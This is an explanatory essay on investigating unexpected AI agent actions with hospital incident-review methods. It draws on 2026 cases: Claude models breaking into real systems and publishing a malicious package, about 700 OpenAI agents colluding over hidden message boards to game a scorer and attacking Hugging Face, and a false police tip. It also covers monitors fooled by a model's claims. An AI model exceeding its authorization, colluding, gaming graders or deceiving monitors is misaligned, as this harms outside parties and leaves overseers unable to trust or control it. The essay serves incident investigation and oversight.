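# Investigating unexpected actions by AI agents with the methods of clinical incident review

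## AI agent incidents and how hospitals review theirs

Clinical incident review is the structured investigation that a hospital carries out after something goes wrong, or nearly goes wrong, in a patient's care. Its best-known form is root cause analysis (RCA), in which a small team reconstructs the event, looks for the underlying conditions that let it happen and chooses remedies. American hospitals adopted the method in the 1990s. Organizations that build and run AI agents now face a comparable task. When an agent does something its instructions did not allow, they have to establish what happened and why, who is responsible and what should change.

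### Agents, transcripts and incidents

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. The model only produces text. Software around it finds the tool requests in that text, carries them out and returns the results, and the model then writes its next step. This loop can run for a long time without human involvement. In the security tests described below, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, counted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work in each run.

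A transcript is the stored record of one such run. It contains the agent's starting instructions, the reasoning the model wrote before acting (its chain of thought), every tool call, and whatever the tools returned. Anthropic's investigators number each passage of reasoning by the action that follows it, so the reasoning for action 100 is the text the model produced between actions 99 and 100. A medical record would look similar if clinicians wrote down their thoughts before every decision.

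An agent incident is an event in which an agent acted outside its instructions or authorization, whether or not harm followed. Health care also counts events that did no harm. NHS England's *Patient Safety Incident Response Framework* covers unintended or unexpected events, including omissions, that "could have or did harm one or more patients", and American hospitals call an event that could have ended badly but did not a "close call" or "near miss". METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases involving the agents of large AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents went against what their users wanted, some left the test environments meant to contain them, and some fabricated results.

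In an agent incident, an AI agent takes a harmful step that nobody asked for while working on a task that somebody had legitimately set. Ordinary software faults and outside attacks need a different sort of inquiry. In a software fault, a component fails to do what its makers designed it to do, as when a server crashes or a network setting leaves a connection open. In an outside attack, a person directs the harmful steps.

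Faults and agent incidents often occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction saying that the Claude models had not "escaped" their test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left it connected to the internet. The open connection was a fault, while the break-ins that followed were agent incidents. An incident can also happen without a fault. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a Claude model live internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions.

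The words "or authorization" in the definition matter because instructions are often incomplete. In the Claude tests, Anthropic asked the models to break into a computer without specifying which systems were in scope. The companies that owned the real systems had never agreed to an attack, and Anthropic could not agree on their behalf. A reviewer who checked only the wording of the task might miss this and find no violation.

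### Two cases from 2026

The first case arose in tests that Anthropic regularly runs to measure how well its Claude models can attack computer systems. In each exercise, a model receives a fictional scenario and must retrieve a hidden piece of data from a target machine. An outside company, Irregular, built the exercises in this case. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, and in seven runs four Claude models gained unauthorized access to real third-party systems. Claude Opus 4.7 accounted for four of those runs, all against a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it in the hour or so before the registry removed it. An internal research model compromised one company's application and stopped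 after concluding that the target was real. Anthropic disclosed these three incidents on July 30, 2026, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), after a review of 141,006 test runs. In September it disclosed a fourth, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems.

The second case also began with security tests. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, and an internal research model drove most of what followed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents circumvented controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found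 a way to exchange messages. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the transcripts. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Before that, the public understanding had been that one or two agents were involved, as the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. A security alert led OpenAI's staff to the agents' activity on July 19, they connected it to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed its involvement on July 21.

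### How a hospital carries out a root cause analysis

The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2* (2015), written by an American expert panel, gives full instructions for such a review. *In Conversation with Jessica Behrhorst about The Evolution of Root Cause Analysis* (Behrhorst, Gale and Van, 2025) reduces the method to three questions: what happened, why it happened, and what the hospital is doing to keep it from happening again.

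**Trigger.** Staff first care for the patient, make the situation safe and set aside any equipment involved. Within 72 hours, one designated person scores the event on a matrix of how severe the outcome was and how probable such an event is. For a close call, the scorer uses the harm that could plausibly have followed. A review begins if the score passes a threshold the hospital set in advance. The panel preferred this risk-based trigger to the more common practice of reviewing only events that injured someone. Close calls occur 10 to 300 times as often as the harmful events they precede, so reviewing them gives a hospital many chances to correct a weakness before it injures a patient.

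Criminal acts, abuse of patients, substance abuse by a provider and acts that the hospital defines as deliberately unsafe go to management or human resources instead of the review process. The panel wanted a strict separation because even the perception that reviews lead to punishment can damage later reviews.

**Team.** A team of four to six people carries out the whole review. It includes a leader who knows the method, an expert in the type of care concerned and someone unfamiliar with that care. The National Patient Safety Foundation also advises hospitals to consider including a patient representative with no connection to the event. People who took part in the event do not sit on the team, because they may feel guilty and press for excessive remedies, or steer the discussion away from their own role. Colleagues also find it hard to ask difficult questions in front of them. Behrhorst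 recalls an older practice of holding large meetings at which leaders asked the staff involved why they had made a bad decision, and says that some people called in sick to avoid them.

**Timeline and interviews.** The team draws the event as a timeline or flow diagram and marks the gaps in its knowledge. To fill them, members visit the site, examine the equipment, and read medical records, policies and maintenance logs. They interview the staff involved and, where possible, the patient and family, who may have seen things the staff did not. The team then uses the finished diagram to compare what happened with what should have happened, and investigates the reason for every deviation.

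**Causal statements.** The team then writes down the contributing factors, with the evidence for each. It must not stop at the first factor it finds or list "human error" as a root cause. The panel reasons that if a well-trained and well-intentioned person makes a mistake in their normal workplace, something there made the mistake easier, and the next person will face the same thing.

PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis* (2019), a primer from a US government agency for research on health care quality, illustrates this with a patient who underwent a heart procedure meant for someone with a similar name. The review found 17 distinct errors, whereas a traditional inquiry might have blamed the nurse who sent the patient without a consent form. The cardiology department's home-made scheduling system, for example, identified patients by name instead of record number. A junior doctor also suspected the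 mistake but did not challenge the cardiologists because the procedure had reached a delicate point.

**Actions.** The team looks for a remedy for each contributing factor, using a ranking called the action hierarchy. Stronger actions, such as buying tubing that fits only the correct connector, depend little on anyone remembering to do the right thing. Checklists and software alerts are intermediate actions, while training, warning labels and new policies are weaker ones. Every review should produce at least one stronger or intermediate action. The work up to this point should take no longer than 30 to 45 days.

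**Follow-up.** The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each proposed action and documents the reason for any rejection. Each approved action has a deadline and one person responsible for it, who has the authority to make the change. The hospital then measures the result. If the action was to introduce a technology that gets staff to clean their hands, an observer might watch 100 patient encounters over a week and expect 95% compliance. That confirms only that staff are using the technology, so the hospital might also look for a 20% fall in the infections that staff pass on. The staff and patients involved in the incident hear the findings and can say whether the proposed actions make sense to them.

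### Where the method came from and how it has changed

Engineers first developed RCA to analyze industrial accidents. Along with it, health care borrowed a theory from research on accidents in industry, transport and the military. *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents* (Vincent, Adams and colleagues, 2024) traces this theory to Jens Rasmussen and James Reason. Reason distinguished active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts or omissions by people in direct contact with the work, such as pilots or nurses. Latent conditions are features of the organization that make those failures more likely, such as fatigue, poor supervision and badly maintained equipment. They may exist for years before an accident draws attention to them.

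Two American institutions made root cause analysis (RCA) routine in hospitals. One was the Joint Commission, which accredits health care organizations. It adopted a policy on what it calls sentinel events in 1996 and, according to PSNet, has required RCA for them since 1997. Its current *Sentinel Event Policy* (2026) defines a sentinel event as a patient safety event that reaches a patient and results in death, severe harm or permanent harm. An accredited organization must complete an analysis and a corrective action plan within 45 business days of learning of the event. It does not have to report the event to the Commission, and the event alone does not affect its accreditation, though willfully failing to respond can.

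The other institution was the Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large public hospital system for former military personnel. Its National Center for Patient Safety built its own RCA program and devised the action hierarchy in 2001. It modelled the hierarchy on a ranking of safety controls that other industries had used for decades to protect workers.

Results were uneven, and hospitals saw the same events recur after they had finished a review. *RCA2* was one response. It keeps the familiar name to avoid confusion but adds a second A, for action, because it treats a review without implemented and measured remedies as a waste of time.

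England has changed what triggers an investigation. Under its 2015 Serious Incident Framework, an event that crossed a defined threshold called for one, with RCA as the recommended approach. The Patient Safety Incident Response Framework replaced it in 2022 and abolished both the threshold and the category of "serious incident". NHS England now asks for a response in proportion to the case. After all NHS trusts had adopted the new framework, the national safety investigator found that staff were positive about it but needed more resources and support to apply it consistently, according to the Clinical Services Journal's *Report highlights healthcare staff have welcomed shift*.

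The London Protocol, which British researchers and clinicians first published under another name in 2000, has moved furthest from the original idea. In the 2024 edition, Vincent and colleagues reject the term "root cause analysis" because it implies one or a few causes, while reviewers usually find many factors combining in unexpected ways. They treat an incident as a "window on the system" and sort contributory factors into eight levels: the patient, the individual staff member, the task, the team, the working environment, technology, organizational management, and the institutional context. Earlier editions had seven levels, and Vincent and colleagues added technology because devices, digital applications and artificial intelligence have changed the setting in which clinicians work. They also want fewer and deeper reviews, and they warn against basing recommendations on a single incident.

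An organization that adapts these methods to AI agents can review every event above a fixed level of harm, as the Joint Commission requires, or score events by risk, or study a group of similar events together. The last option probably suits agents well, because a developer may have thousands of transcripts from the same test.

### What changes when the subject is an agent

All these methods assume that the one who acted was a person. Several of their steps work differently when it was an AI agent.

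An investigator can rerun an AI agent from the moment before an incident, whereas a hospital cannot return a nurse to the same situation with no knowledge of what followed. Rerunning is possible because a model's weights, the numbers set in training that govern its behaviour, normally stay fixed during a run, and the transcript preserves what the model saw. In a method called resampling, a developer goes back to the point just before the decisive action, lets the model continue many times and counts how often it acts the same way. The investigator can also edit what the model sees to test whether a particular instruction or clue led to the action.

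A single run can also be misleading. Anthropic's internal research model stopped its attack after concluding that the target was real, which looked reassuring. But when Anthropic resampled the run, the model kept attacking in most of the new versions. Outsiders depend on the developer for the model access that this kind of work requires. METR has asked that independent investigators be able to run the models involved and study their training data.

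Interviews change even more when the subject is an agent. Hospital teams interview the people involved because they remember things that no record contains. An agent generally has no memory of a past run apart from the transcript, so the investigator supplies the transcript and the model generates new text in reply. The reasoning in the transcript was written during the event, but it too may omit or misstate what produced the action, so it may not be testimony in the human sense. In July Anthropic wrote that the models had believed the real systems were part of the exercise. By September it had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed.

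Hospitals promise not to punish honest error mainly so that staff will report it and speak freely. It is unclear what such a promise could mean to an agent, but the promise still matters for the engineers and contractors who set up the test. Anthropic referred to a "blameless postmortem culture" when it first described its incidents.

An agent also exists in many copies. *RCA2* advises against focusing on the individual because disciplining one nurse leaves the next in the same conditions. Copies of a model share tendencies as well as conditions, so whatever led one copy to act may lead the others to act too. In this respect the model is more like a type of infusion pump than a nurse, and the review can count its tendencies among the contributing conditions, along with the wording of the task and the state of the network.

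Finally, the developer can change the agent by training. Staff training ranks among the weaker actions in the hospital hierarchy because people forget and new people arrive. Training a model changes the weights that every copy of the new version will share, so its place in the hierarchy is open to argument. A developer can also search the training data for the origin of a behavior, whereas a hospital team can hardly search a doctor's whole education for the origin of a habit. Anthropic did so for Claude Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause. After further training, the model may no longer behave like the one that acted, so reviewers need an unaltered copy of the original version, just as a hospital sets aside a faulty pump before a technician repairs it.

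## Finding incidents, choosing which to investigate and appointing the reviewers

### Most incidents produce no report

Hospitals rely mainly on their own staff to report incidents, and staff report only some of them. The Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services measured the gap in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). Nurses screened the medical records of a national sample of Medicare patients for signs of harm, and physicians reviewed the suspicious cases. The Inspector General's office then asked the hospitals which of the harm events were in their reporting systems, and about 14% were. For most of the missing events, administrators said staff had not thought the event was something to report. The office repeated the study with patients discharged in October 2018 and reported in 2025 that hospitals had captured about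 half of the harm events and investigated few of those they captured.

Much of an AI agent's work has no human witness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and the first public sign of trouble came from the victim, Hugging Face. The Decoder noted that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realized its agents were responsible. Anthropic began to search its past tests only after OpenAI went public. Its staff came across the January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

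### Searching the transcripts

A developer has a large store of transcripts, so it can review millions of runs the way the Inspector General reviewed a sample of patients. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic relied on AI agents for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. The agents missed a batch of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, and the fourth incident was in that batch.

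Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. These included all the runs of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity and many training runs. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. Those incidents comprise seven runs, or about one in 1.3 million of the flagged transcripts.

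The low escalation rate kept the work manageable, but it does not measure how many incidents the search missed. The first stage could pass on only transcripts that contained a trace of the internet. An agent that took over the developer's internal systems might leave no such trace. At OpenAI, for example, agents exchanged messages by creating directories on an internal server that supplied software packages.

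The second stage relied on Claude to read other Claude transcripts. Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness. These monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 run because they treated the model's written claim that nothing it touched was real as true. The large search caught that incident, but the same kind of claim could mislead a reviewing model in other cases. A search also cannot find anything an agent has kept out of its transcript.

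The search found all four known incidents again, but this was a small test. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴), and one that misses half would do so 6% of the time. All four incidents also came from tests built by the same partner, so the result is little evidence of how well the search finds other kinds of incident.

Reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts would not establish how many incidents the search missed, because serious incidents are rare. If people read 3,000 of the 472 million unflagged transcripts and found nothing, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, or more than 470,000 missed cases. A developer would learn more by adding transcripts of known incidents to the collection, including some that did not involve the internet, and counting how many the search returns.

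### Scoring a close call

A thorough search will usually turn up more events than an organization can investigate. The *RCA2* panel's matrix, introduced above, scores them by severity and probability, and a score of 3 requires a full review.

| | Catastrophic | Major | Moderate | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Frequent** | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| **Occasional** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Uncommon** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
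| **Remote** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

An event at OpenAI illustrates how this would work for an agent. On June 26, 2026, eleven days before the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, a model gained administrator access to Artifactory, the internal server from which OpenAI's agents install software packages. OpenAI told METR that this was the first time a model had done so. Suppose a safety officer had learned of it the same day, and nobody outside the company had been harmed.

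The panel's severity grades describe injuries to patients, so the officer would need equivalents for an AI company, written in advance. "Major" might cover a break-in at another organization, and "minor" a problem that staff can repair internally. The event's actual outcome was minor, which would score 1 however often such events happened. But a close call is graded by the harm it could plausibly have caused. Whoever controls a package server can tamper with the software that other agents install, and the server is a plausible route to the internet because it fetches packages from outside, so the officer could reasonably grade the event "major".

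The score now depends on probability. On the panel's scale, "frequent" means an event may happen several times a year, and "uncommon" means it may happen once in two to five years. If the officer thought the event was a one-off and chose "uncommon", the score would be 2 and a review would not be mandatory. But agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, as OpenAI later disclosed. An officer who knew this would probably choose "frequent", score the event 3 and open a review before the attack on Hugging Face began.

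A scale in years suits agents badly. An event with a probability of one in 100,000 per run would occur about 4,800 times in a collection the size of Anthropic's, so almost anything that can happen counts as frequent. Estimating a rate per run and multiplying it by the number of planned runs would work better. The officer should also write down the reasons for a score on the day they give it, since anyone who knows about the July attack will find it easy to give the June 26 incident a 3.

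### Choosing by what a review could teach

Under England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, the officer would first consider what the organization could learn. Each NHS organization writes a plan, based on its own past incidents, that matches types of event to types of response. Responses range from a quick discussion among the staff involved to a full investigation. Some events always require a full investigation, including deaths probably due to problems in care. If an organization already understands why something keeps happening and is working to fix it, it can put its effort into that work instead of another review.

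On June 26, this approach would have favored investigating the wider pattern. If OpenAI could not yet explain why its agents kept finding ways around their isolation, it could have learned a lot by investigating the message boards since May, with the Artifactory run as one example among many. Meanwhile, the engineers could have held a short review of how a model obtained administrator rights.

The English approach can reveal patterns that a matrix misses because it scores one event at a time, but it leaves more to the organization's discretion. A company in a hurry to finish a model could decide that it already understood a problem and not investigate it. NHS organizations agree their plans with the local bodies that commission their services, but an AI developer may have no outside party in that role. It would therefore be sensible to use a plan for most events but require a review of any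 event that scores above a fixed threshold.

### METR's record of agent incidents

Both hospital methods give most weight to harm. An agent's conduct also matters, because other copies of the model may behave the same way where the stakes are higher. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* grades conduct on two scales. The overreach scale measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and the deception scale covers the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

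Each scale has four tiers, which METR defines by the oversight needed to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of its task. Further up, it gets past routine security or monitoring, and in the highest tier it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A Claude Opus 4.7 grader then places each incident within its tier. Its overreach rating depends on how much difficulty a person would have had in doing what the agent did, and its deception rating on how difficult it would have been to detect the behavior reliably. Seven of the incidents come from Anthropic's safety documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, so for those the grader was in effect scoring its own model.

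Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from logs, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents if companies had applied it. That conclusion holds only for incidents that somebody found, because an incident in which the agent successfully erased the evidence would probably not be in the collection.

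METR's collection of incidents cannot show which company's agents misbehave most often. METR took 18 incidents from its own tests, choosing the most interesting from more than 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents. Anthropic had published 21 of those, which probably reflects how much it discloses. Companies supplied the last two anonymously. METR cannot rule out that companies missed or did not report much more severe incidents.

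The scales are still useful for choosing cases. The Artifactory event would rank fairly high for overreach even if it had done no damage. A developer could add a rule to review every case in which an agent gets past routine security, whatever the outcome. Applying the rule takes some investigation, however, because METR's definition of overreach depends on what the agent knew.

### Reporting to governments

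Some laws set a deadline for telling the authorities, and it may expire long before an investigation is complete.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with over $500 million in annual revenue | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
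| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Originally August 2, 2026; EU lawmakers have moved to postpone the high-risk rules, to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems |

Many agent incidents fall below these thresholds. California's law covers loss of control of a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside tests designed to elicit such behavior and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company might fall into neither category.

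An early report is also likely to contain mistakes. Anthropic warned that its July 30 statement reflected its understanding at the time, and the September assessment withdrew one of the statement's main claims, about what the models had believed. The first report should separate what the logs show from any explanation of why the agent acted.

### Telling the people affected

English care providers have a legal duty to tell patients when something has gone wrong. For NHS bodies, this duty of candour dates from November 2014 and applies to unintended or unexpected incidents that appear to have caused, or could cause, at least moderate harm. The provider must tell the patient or family in person as soon as reasonably practicable, without waiting for its investigation to finish. It must give a true account of everything it knows so far, explain what further inquiries it will make, apologize,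 and then follow up in writing. Failure to notify can be a criminal offence.

A case in Philadelphia shows what can happen without such a duty. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the model filled out a form there indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later.

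Two days later the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts the behavior it had found into four categories:

- exploiting a basic flaw in software to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages

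In another case, a model submitted forms to an unnamed government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described the real-world impact of all these cases as minimal and considered them much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

The company that runs an agent is poorly placed to decide alone how much an incident matters to someone else. The Philadelphia tip had been marked as spam, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable". The headline of Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their objection that such "cases involve real victims, grieving families".

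England's statutory duty would probably not have covered an event this mild. Its sequence is still a good standard for a developer, because the first conversation with those affected comes before the finished report. An investigator should also record when the organization discovered the event and when it told those affected. The 81 days combine the delay in discovering the event with the delay in disclosing it, and the two need different remedies. At OpenAI, most of the delay was in detection. The company disclosed its involvement one day after linking its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, but more than a week after the attack started.

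Anthropic notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It left the organizations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Hospitals owe candour to the patient or family, and the equivalent person in an agent incident may not be the website's owner. If detectives had followed up the false tip, the victim's relatives could have suffered too.

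### What METR asked for and what it got

*RCA2* gives the review to a team inside the hospital. If an AI company does the same, its staff may be judging a model they trained, a test they set up and a product the company sells. METR responded to the Hugging Face incident in July 2026 by proposing investigations that independent researchers would lead or at least review in depth.

According to The Decoder, the proposal has two groups of questions. The first concerns the behavior itself, including which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second concerns causes. Investigators would try to trace the behavior to particular training runs, find out whether it emerged suddenly, and judge whether the developer's planned remedies would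 work.

METR reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, the day after it published the proposal. The terms were much narrower.

| | METR's proposal | The Hugging Face investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months, with shorter inquiries for basic facts | Six days on site, over three visits |
| Records | Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, supplied by OpenAI |
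| Models | Ability to run every model involved | No access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Training | Searches of the training data and, ideally, experiments that remove parts of it | Out of scope |
| Staff | Interviews | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Remedies | Assessment of whether they address the causes | Out of scope |

OpenAI permitted seven questions: which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI asked METR to add the last question.

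METR's review covered June 26 to July 13, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR could not examine whether the incident belonged to a broader pattern, whether the safeguards worked, or how well OpenAI was conducting its own investigation. The findings are therefore much stronger on what happened than on why it happened.

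The repeat visits improved the evidence considerably. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit and at first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI eventually provided another 1,196, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. METR traced a random sample of messages back to the runs that produced them, and estimated that its transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A reviewer who receives a selected set of records can check its coverage in the same way.

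OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the engagement. It limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report to the company contained more than 100. It also removed some context about how the research model was trained and used. METR said at the top of its report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to its conclusions.

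METR's team of three could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process. It delegated much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which also ran about 5% of the agents in the incident. Hospitals keep people who took part in an event off the review team, and METR's experience suggests the rule is useful here too. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocuous description, and the analysis agent did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR found that Sol often adopted the perspective of the agent it was reviewing, and METR could not rule out that Sol had deliberately misled the investigators. A different developer's model would have had no part in the incident, though it could also have made errors.

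### Whether such an investigation is independent

The company under investigation chose the dates, agreed the questions, selected the data and could remove passages from the result. It could also decline to invite METR the next time. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues against relying on METR to oversee another developer, Anthropic, because METR lacks the staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

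METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. It said it chose its approach because its work depends on good relationships with companies and because it did not want to discourage them from voluntarily sharing information about incidents. METR acknowledged that these concerns had affected its judgment during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive conclusions. It had no power to compel OpenAI to cooperate, so the alternative to limited access was probably no access. The published findings were also unflattering to OpenAI. They included the number of agents on the message board and the number that joined the attack, which suggests that OpenAI did not use its right of redaction to hide the scale of the incident.

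The terms of other agreements in 2026 varied widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. METR's investigators had much greater access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Greater access may therefore give investigators better evidence for their findings but leave readers less able to check them.

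Anthropic made a more general commitment on October 15, 2026. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms gave them less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September.

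Access alone will not settle every dispute. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standardized safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. Cotra was one of the METR researchers who worked at OpenAI, but wrote in a personal capacity. Investigating an agent takes more judgment than checking a company's books against an accepted accounting standard, so readers need to see more of the evidence.

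METR is also investigating the four Claude incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic runs for eight weeks and can be extended. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. Counted from the announcement on September 9, the eight weeks would have ended in early November. METR's *Updates*, which lists its publications up to November 5, includes no report on these incidents. This is weak evidence that METR had not published one, because the list omits the August report on Hugging Face.

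England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which has operated under its own statute since October 2023, chooses which serious safety questions in health care to investigate. It can enter premises and require people to provide documents and answer questions. METR has none of these powers. In 2025 the British government announced plans to move the body into the Care Quality Commission, which regulates care providers, so it may not stay separate.

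The English body also keeps much of its evidence confidential, but for the benefit of witnesses. It generally may not disclose what people tell it, though it can publish protected evidence where the benefit to patient safety justifies it. Nobody can use its reports in court to establish liability without the High Court's permission. One of OpenAI's November agreements gives the company more control over the publication of what its employees say. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behavior, cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. A nurse can describe a danger to the English investigator without the hospital having to confirm it first, but Apollo's terms give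 an engineer at an AI company no comparable protection. Engineers may also be more cautious since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October.

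## Securing the record and checking whether it is true

The first response to an incident can destroy the evidence. Engineers trying to stop an agent shut down its containers, reinstall the machines it reached and cancel its credentials, and any of these steps may erase something a reviewer needs. Hospitals deal with this by setting aside the equipment involved, but an AI company has more to preserve, including the model, the software that ran it and the state of the systems it touched.

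### What to keep

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) starts from the possible causes of an incident and lists, in three parts, the evidence that would test each one.

| Category | What to keep | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | The developer's standing instructions, the user's requests, web pages and other outside material, the model's reasoning, its actions and outputs, and the inputs and outputs of every other component, all with timestamps and identifiers | Did a web page contain instructions that diverted the agent? |
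| System documentation and access | Technical documentation, a change log for each version, the settings in use, the surrounding code, and a secure way for investigators to use the model | Did the behavior begin after an update? |
| Tool information | Each tool's name and version, what it allowed, how the agent got access to it, its errors, and its state before, during and after the agent used it | Did the user supply the password, or did the agent find it? |

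The third category matters because even a complete activity log can leave out something important. If an agent works through a browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which may not show whether the agent or the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

Public incident databases contain almost none of this material because they depend on news reports and voluntary submissions. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a flaw through which a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data. An outsider cannot tell from the public advisories whether the model mistook the hidden instructions for the user's own or recognized them as malicious and complied anyway, and these two failures need different repairs.

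Even a small omission can create a lot of work for investigators. The transcripts OpenAI gave METR had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so METR had to estimate those from moments when an agent came across the time, such as when it ran a command that returned the date. In about 139,000 checks against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst estimate was about nine hours off. The checks came disproportionately from stretches of transcript where known times were plentiful, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

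To re-run an incident later, investigators need the exact version of the model and its settings, as well as a readable log. The settings include any random seed and the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies. Investigators also need the surrounding code and the state of the environment: files, installed software, network rules and the contents of any website the agent read. Websites change, so someone has to copy them soon after the incident.

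Investigators also need the model's full input at each step. When a run becomes too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. This happened twice in the Claude Mythos 5 run. Anthropic later interrupted copies of that run at many points to ask whether the model's actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged the possibility in almost none of its answers just before the second compaction, and in about 40% of them just after. A developer that stores only one continuous log may be unable to reconstruct which text the model was given when it acted.

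### Stopping the agent without losing the evidence

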